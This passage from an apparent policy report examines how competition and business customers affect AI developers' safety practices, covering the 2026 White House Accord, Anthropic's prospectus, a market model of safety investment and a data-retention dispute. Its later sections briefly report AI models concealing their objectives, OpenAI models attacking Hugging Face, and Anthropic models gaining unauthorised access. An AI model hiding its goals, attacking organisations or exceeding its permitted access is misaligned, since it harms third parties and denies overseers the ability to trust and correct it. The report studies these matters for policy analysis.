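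Outside testing has grown too. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in a 2025 pilot. Felstead describes how the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, funds independent research and lets developers share safety information. Competitors that cared only about sales would be reluctant to help each other like this.

The evidence on spending is poor because developers do not publish comparable figures for safety. In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the compute it had secured by then to a team working on how to control AI far more capable than people. Fortune reported in May 2024 that the team never received it and that the company repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips. Jan Leike, one of the team's leaders, resigned that month and said that safety had taken second place to products. The unkept promise is stronger evidence than a general complaint because it specified an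 amount, but OpenAI may have spent more on other kinds of safety work in the meantime.

In September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would delay selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions". The remark suggests he expected public shareholders to make such decisions harder. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites reports from the same day that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. Private investors also want a return, so the delay removed only some of the commercial pressure on OpenAI.

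### What Anthropic told investors about restraint

Anthropic's prospectus devotes about 90 of its roughly 300 pages to risks. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes the company's admission that its safeguards "are incomplete" and that people have already circumvented them. Nolan reports that the company also warns it may become less able to measure whether its models are aligned, because they have become better at concealing their objectives. Anthropic relies on its models for a growing part of its safety research, so a misaligned model could undermine the work meant to detect it. The company adds that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the losses from a catastrophe.

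Lawyers list even unlikely risks in a prospectus because doing so protects the company if shareholders sue. The warnings are therefore only modest evidence of what Anthropic's managers believe. The company's statements to investors about its plans are more useful evidence, because investors will judge the company by what it does.

Mowshowitz concludes that Anthropic will accept embedded evaluators under "Pacing the Frontier", a plan to slow frontier development, but will adopt the plan's other measures only if they apply across the industry. Mowshowitz also thinks the filing plays down the danger and the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, to make Anthropic look like a normal business. If so, the need to attract shareholders has affected the company's statements about safety, though perhaps not yet its practices.

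Shareholders would have trouble forcing Anthropic to hurry. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that the company must legally balance shareholders' financial interests with the interests of the people it affects and its stated purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI. A trust whose members have no financial stake can generally choose a majority of the directors. The co-founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. Mowshowitz, however, thinks that the trust looks like a body for good governance rather than for AI safety, and that the founders and employees together can overrule it.

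However voting power is divided, Anthropic can meet its compute contracts only if customers keep buying its models or investors keep buying its shares. Even a board that put safety first would have to weigh a six-month delay against those contracts, so the contracts may limit the company's restraint more than its shareholders do.

Developers could slow down without losing customers to a rival if they agreed to do it together, but such an agreement could break competition law, which generally forbids competitors to agree to restrict what they produce. Felstead lists output restrictions among the antitrust concerns that safety cooperation raises. In 2024, Anthropic asked the American government for guidance on what such cooperation the law allows. Even if a court would approve a joint pause, companies' lawyers may oppose it for fear of an antitrust case, and companies may also use that fear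 as an excuse not to pause.

### The White House Accord

The government had a chance to support a common limit on speed in September 2026. On September 29 Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence together with leaders of five developers (Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI) and of the chipmaker Nvidia. Mascellino describes four layers of control that companies training and deploying frontier models should set up:

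- internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, covering cyber, biological and chemical risks and unintended hacking;
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether staff have fixed any problems;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls;
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them and oversees the repairs.

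The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. If all six pay for similar audits, the expense won't put any of them at a competitive disadvantage to the others, which should make skimping less attractive.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Duball found no announced means of enforcing it (*White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). The accord does not limit how fast developers go, so Gan expects the race to continue at the same pace, though audits could still lower the risk. Wheeler (2026) objects that the companies can still define the scope and scale of their own oversight (*Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*). For example, an auditor might confirm that a developer had run every test in its plan, even if the plan allowed only a week for testing.

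Amodei called the accord "a start", and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg used almost the same words. The accord allows for later laws. Amazon and Microsoft, which also develop models, did not sign it, and neither did any Chinese developer.

An earlier order shows companies influencing the time available for checks more directly. A May 2026 draft of the presidential order would have given the government 90 days to review powerful models before release. The version Trump signed in June allowed 30. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* cites a consultant, Craig McDonogh, who said Trump had delayed signing the stricter version after objections from industry figures, including the venture capitalist David Sacks. The change from 90 to 30 days is well documented, but the explanation rests on an outsider's account, and those who objected may have worried about China as well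 as sales.

### How developers compare

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 experts, chaired by Bengio, identifies competition as one obstacle to managing AI risks because it gives developers a reason to put speed ahead of testing and safeguards. It also found that 12 companies published or updated safety frameworks for frontier models in 2025, so developers were writing more rules while competition was intensifying. The report reflects what well-informed people find plausible, and it does not estimate how much testing competition has removed.

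Independent ratings give a rough measure of developers' safety practices. In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter control of advanced AI, published grades that a panel of outside experts had given to eight developers. Anthropic and OpenAI each received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers Z.ai and DeepSeek each received a D, and Alibaba a D−. No developer scored above a D for its plans to keep control of AI more capable than people.

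Anthropic, which depends most on business customers, got better safety grades than Meta, which has almost none for its AI. We would expect the opposite if revenue from firms were the main thing that damaged safety practice. Anthropic's founders may have cared more about safety from the beginning. Developers who have fallen behind may also cut more corners to catch up, as the participants in the race experiment did. However, the panel relied heavily on what companies publish, which favours those that publish a lot, and it gave the grades before the policy changes and incidents of 2026.

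### How far commercial pressure is to blame

Competition has clearly weakened written commitments. OpenAI's framework makes its safeguards partly conditional on what rivals do, and Anthropic named competitors as a reason for giving up its promise to pause. There is good evidence that release deadlines made testing less careful at OpenAI, but only thin evidence that they did so at other companies.

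Corporate demand in particular is much harder to blame. No business customer appears in the documents or accounts of these cases as the reason for a shorter test or a weaker safeguard. The executives who wanted to release on time may have been thinking of insurers and banks, or just as easily of consumers, investors or Google's next model. Anthropic's compute contracts are a plausible link between sales and haste, but nobody has shown that they changed a particular decision.

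Developers already hold records that could help show whether commercial pressure shortens testing. If it does, testing should be shorter when a rival has just released a strong model or a large contract is up for renewal than in quiet months. An outside auditor with access to test logs, release plans and sales records could make that comparison for each model. The accord lets the companies decide whether any auditor sees all three.

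## Which kinds of safety business customers pay for

Insurers don't want a model that invents policy terms or leaks medical records, so a developer can win business by preventing such failures. Competition has weakened some safety commitments, but it also gives developers a reason to make models reliable, secure and lawful. The benefit depends on who is harmed when a model fails.

### Harm to the buyer and harm to others

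Suppose better testing lowers an insurer's yearly chance of a $20 million data leak from 2% to 1%. The insurer would save $200,000 a year on average and should be willing to pay up to that much more for the better-tested model.

Suppose another safeguard makes it one percentage point less likely each year that criminals will use the model for attacks costing hospitals, shops and banks $5 billion. The safeguard is worth $50 million a year to society. If the insurer would bear a thousandth of the damage, perhaps through claims on cyber policies it has sold, the safeguard is worth only $50,000 a year to it. The insurer gets this benefit whether or not it is the developer's customer. A thousand firms in the same position could pay for the safeguard together, but each has an incentive to let the others pay.

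| Failure | Who bears most of the loss | What one insurer would pay to prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| The model misreads an invoice and overpays a claim | The insurer | Up to the money it would lose |
| The model reveals a policyholder's medical records | The policyholder, and the insurer through fines and lost business | Up to its own part of the loss |
| A criminal uses the model to attack a hospital | The hospital and its patients | Very little |
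| The developer loses control of a model | Possibly everyone | Very little, since one purchase hardly changes the risk |

Laws can make buyers liable for harm to others. If policyholders can sue an insurer over leaked records, the insurer has more reason to prevent leaks. Some safeguards protect both the buyer and other people. Detecting a firm's stolen password, for example, helps the firm and anyone the thief would have attacked.

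### One developer and several competing clients

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models how much a market would invest in safety when one developer sells a model to several competing firms. The model lowers each firm's costs but also causes accidents, such as bad advice to a customer, which can damage the firm's reputation or lead to a fine. Extra safety training makes accidents rarer. There are four steps:

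1. The developer chooses how much safety training to do.
2. It bargains with each firm separately over the fee.
3. Each firm chooses how much safety training to add for its own use.
4. The firms decide how much to produce and compete for customers.

A firm's cost per unit of output, before the fee, is:

*c* = *a* + *b* / (*k* + *n*^ρ)^β

Here *n* is the number of safety examples the developer trains on, and *k* is the number the firm adds. The cost with a perfectly trained model is *a*, and *b* measures how expensive accidents are. The exponent ρ is below 1 because the developer's general examples fit a firm's work less well than the firm's own. If ρ is 0.5, 10,000 of the developer's examples are worth 100 of the firm's. If β is 1, doubling the total halves the cost of accidents.

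Competing firms invest more in safety than would maximise their industry's profit, because part of each firm's gain comes at its rivals' expense. In a market of five insurers whose policies are fairly close substitutes (0.5 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1), one that has fewer accidents can charge less and win customers. For every $3.50 it gains this way, the other four lose $2 between them, so the industry gains only $1.50. With β at 1, Tsoy's formulas imply that each insurer ends up with about 53% more safety data than would maximise their combined profit.

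This extra investment is not necessarily wasteful. If the calculation includes what consumers gain from lower prices and higher output, the same five insurers invest about 3% too little. Even that measure leaves out the direct harm that accidents do to consumers.

The developer has a different problem because it pays for safety training before it negotiates fees. Suppose the training would cost $3 million and save each of the five insurers $1 million. It is worth doing, since the total saving is $5 million. But once the developer has spent the money, it can't use the cost as a bargaining point. If it gets half of each insurer's saving, it receives $2.5 million and loses $500,000, so it does not do the training. All six companies would be better off if each insurer had promised $700,000 in advance, but separate negotiations over fees do not produce such a promise.

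When the developer invests too little in safety, the insurers make up the whole shortfall as long as they also do safety training. The final product is just as safe, but five firms each pay for work the developer could have done once. If the insurers do no safety training, their customers get a less safe product. Strong competition between the insurers can reduce the developer's shortfall or even turn it into an excess, because each insurer will then pay more for a safer model.

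In Tsoy's model, a developer invests more in safety if it charges a flat subscription than if it charges per token. In the example above, charging per token reduces the developer's return on safety by about 14%. Anthropic earns most of its revenue from usage fees, so it is closer to the per-token case.

Tsoy also finds that fines for accidents raise *b*, which increases safety investment, and that minimum standards never reduce that investment. But very strict rules could make firms give up the AI model or drive the developer out of the market. In an earlier model by Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, with only one client firm, weak regulation could lower safety.

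The main analysis has only one developer, so it leaves out competition between developers to offer the safest model. Tsoy also excludes catastrophic risks and considers only smaller errors that become rarer with more training data. In this analysis, a firm has more accidents the more it uses AI, and it pays for them. An AI model that escaped its developer's control could do enormous damage to people who never bought anything from either company, so Tsoy's fairly encouraging result about competing clients does not apply to that risk.

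### Anthropic's 30-day rule

In 2026, a dispute over stored data tested whether business customers would accept a safeguard that mostly protects other people. On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5, which has fewer restrictions, to approved organisations. Anthropic would store every prompt and answer for at least 30 days. Telecom Live's *Microsoft is not the only company ‘warning’ about using Anthropic Claude Fable* reports that the rule applied even to firms that had negotiated zero data retention, meaning that the developer keeps no prompts or answers.

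Anthropic wanted the data because an attacker can split the work across many requests that each look innocent. OpenAI's head of product policy, Aleah Houze, gave the example of someone who asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation and, in another, asks what security tools can detect. A system that deletes each conversation immediately cannot connect the two.

In an August risk report, Anthropic said its decision to require data logs would "pose real risks to our business success", especially if competitors did not follow, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). On August 19, OpenAI instead announced tests of a system that looks for misuse across related conversations but sends OpenAI only a narrow warning signal, without the prompts or answers.

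Several large firms limited their use of Anthropic's new models. Microsoft stopped letting its own staff choose Fable 5 in GitHub Copilot, though it still sold the model to customers. PYMNTS's *Nvidia and Palantir Restrict Anthropic’s Fable Over Data Retention* (2026) reports that Nvidia, the software company Palantir, the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton and the drugmaker Novo Nordisk also limited their use.

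The customers' objections were mostly practical. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that when a firm lets another supplier store its data, it has to notify its own customers and change its contracts. Many firms must also follow strict rules about who may see legal advice or drug-safety reports. An insurer with medical files would have similar concerns.

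*Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reports that Anthropic dropped the requirement less than three months after the release. Its replacement, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, lets customers store the data in their own cloud accounts. Anthropic's software scans the data for signs of serious misuse and sends any warnings to the customer's staff, without requiring an Anthropic employee to look at it. Until the system was ready, eligible customers could use Fable with zero data retention. *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that by November 23, business customers could keep prompts and responses on their own servers. Anthropic's *Covered Models* still lists 30 days as the default retention period for everyone else.

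Business customers clearly caused this change, but it is less clear how much it reduced safety. The temporary arrangement was weaker by Anthropic's own reasoning, since the company had said that effective detection requires storing data, though it still checked each request as it arrived. The permanent system may work at least as well as the old rule when a thief uses an insurer's stolen password, because the insurer's security staff know what normal use looks like. It may work less well if the attacker is on that security team, or if an attack involves accounts at several firms and each firm sees only its own warnings.

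Competition probably improved the design. Customers could realistically choose OpenAI's system instead, and both developers looked for ways to detect misuse without reading clients' files. More than 100 customers helped Anthropic, including every American bank that regulators consider important to the global financial system. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that these were self-selected large buyers, so their views may not be typical.

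These customers gave time and advice, but Anthropic does not charge them extra for the safeguards. They pay only their cloud provider for storage.

### What the safeguards cost in sales

Anthropic has not published a figure for sales lost to the 30-day rule. Mowshowitz lists the rule among several likely reasons for slower growth in the third quarter, though revenue still rose 47%. Firms that avoided Fable could keep using older Claude models with zero data retention, so Anthropic may have lost little of their business.

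The company presents its new safeguards as a way to sell more. It quotes one client who said the safeguards let it use AI in regulated and sensitive areas that had been off limits. This testimonial is believable, but developers do not publish testimonials from firms that chose a competitor. It also concerns control of the client's own data, which is the kind of safety a buyer has most reason to want.

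Stopping misuse by other customers is harder to sell. Anthropic told investors that stricter enforcement against customers who break its rules could slow its growth, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Customers It Flagged Accounted for 5% to 7% of Revenue* (2026). Some of these customers may have broken only commercial terms. But when Anthropic cuts off a dangerous customer, it loses the revenue, while most of the benefit goes to people who don't pay it.

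Chakravorti (2026) makes a similar complaint about disclosure in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*. The filing describes the risks to investors at length but contains little about the risks to everyone else. Chakravorti wants AI companies to publish a second prospectus covering those risks.

### A customer that wanted fewer limits

In its dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon objected to the company's bans on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. These bans protect people other than the buyer.

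The US government used Claude partly through Palantir, whose software helped officials find patterns in classified data. Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) reports that tensions between the Pentagon and Anthropic escalated over the military's use of Claude in the operation to capture Venezuela's Nicolás Maduro. A senior official said an Anthropic executive had asked Palantir whether the raid involved Claude. The official also said the government might end its partnership with Anthropic but would need an orderly replacement.

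President Trump then gave federal agencies six months to phase out Anthropic's products, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO set for blastoff in key test for AI boom*. The Pentagon also restricted military contractors' use of the company's technology. Holmes, Muppidi and colleagues noted in *Anthropic-Palantir Partnership at Risk After Pentagon Decision* that this could force Palantir to cut ties with Anthropic. A contractor could have to drop Claude even if it had no objection to Anthropic's limits. In May, eight other companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, agreed to allow any lawful use of their technology on classified networks.

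Nolan reports that in August a federal district court found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic and violated its right to free speech. In September, a divided appeals court upheld the Pentagon's decision to label the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case.

Other customers did not leave in large numbers. Anthropic overtook OpenAI among Ramp's customers in April, and its quarterly revenue more than tripled between the first and third quarters. Some buyers may have admired the refusal, but Claude's success in programming is enough to explain the growth. Ramp's customers include few of the large contractors that have the most to lose from offending the Pentagon.

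The dispute does suggest that corporate demand can support caution, because a developer with thousands of business customers can afford to refuse a powerful buyer. A developer that depended on the government for half its revenue might have given in.

### Procurement, audits and insurance

Large firms usually question a supplier about security before signing a contract. Willing suggests asking an AI developer what data it keeps, whether any person can read it, where it is stored, who holds the encryption keys and which countries' authorities could access it. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* raises the concern that a government might also be able to see data a developer stores for safety monitoring. Good answers to these questions would not show that the developer can control its most advanced models.

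Buyers also want to know whether the service will continue. On June 12, 2026, three days after launching Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic switched them off because of an American export-control order that was separate from the Pentagon dispute. The government lifted the restrictions some weeks later, and Anthropic then restored access. The research firm Gartner advised companies to build systems that can work with more than one model. An insurer that followed this advice for continuity could also leave a careless developer more easily.

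Audits could help buyers judge risks they cannot see. Under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a bank can keep its own logs, encrypted with keys it controls, but those logs do not show how the developer tests an unreleased model. The bank would need an outside auditor to check that, and it has little reason to pay for one if the audit would mainly benefit people unconnected to the bank.

Insurance can reward safety if insurers charge clients less for using safer models. If an audit lowers a client's expected losses from AI errors from $500,000 to $300,000 a year, an insurer could cut the premium by up to $200,000, and the client would have good reason to pay $50,000 for the audit. This works best for frequent, moderate losses, because insurers can use past claims to estimate how much audits reduce them.

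A firm has a weaker incentive to pay for safety when the possible damage exceeds what the firm is worth. Suppose a firm worth $1 billion has a 0.1% chance of causing $50 billion of damage. The expected harm is $50 million, but the firm can lose no more than it is worth, so its own expected loss is only $1 million. It would not spend $2 million to remove the risk unless the law required it to. Liability would give a developer such as Anthropic, whose shares are worth about $1.4 trillion, a much stronger incentive than it would give a client of this size. But Anthropic has told investors that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe, and no court could compensate the victims of human extinction.

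### Whether buyers leave after a safety failure

No business in these cases changed supplier because a developer's model had harmed someone else. Microsoft, Nvidia and the others that restricted Fable did so because they objected to a safeguard. The Pentagon did replace a supplier, but it did so because the supplier insisted on limits.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's sales kept growing in 2026 despite incidents that gave customers an obvious reason to leave. OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face and other organisations by mid-August, when the company paused some of its training, but its run-rate revenue from enterprise customers doubled in the third quarter. On July 30, Anthropic reported three cases of unauthorised access by its own models.

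Some customers may have left without saying why, and growth elsewhere would hide their departure. Many of Anthropic's customers on Ramp had switched from another AI supplier, but payment records do not show why. Large firms also need time to move, so some could still leave when their contracts end. Even a firm that cared deeply about the attacks might have stayed, because Meta had disclosed an incident too, and it was not obvious which supplier was safer.
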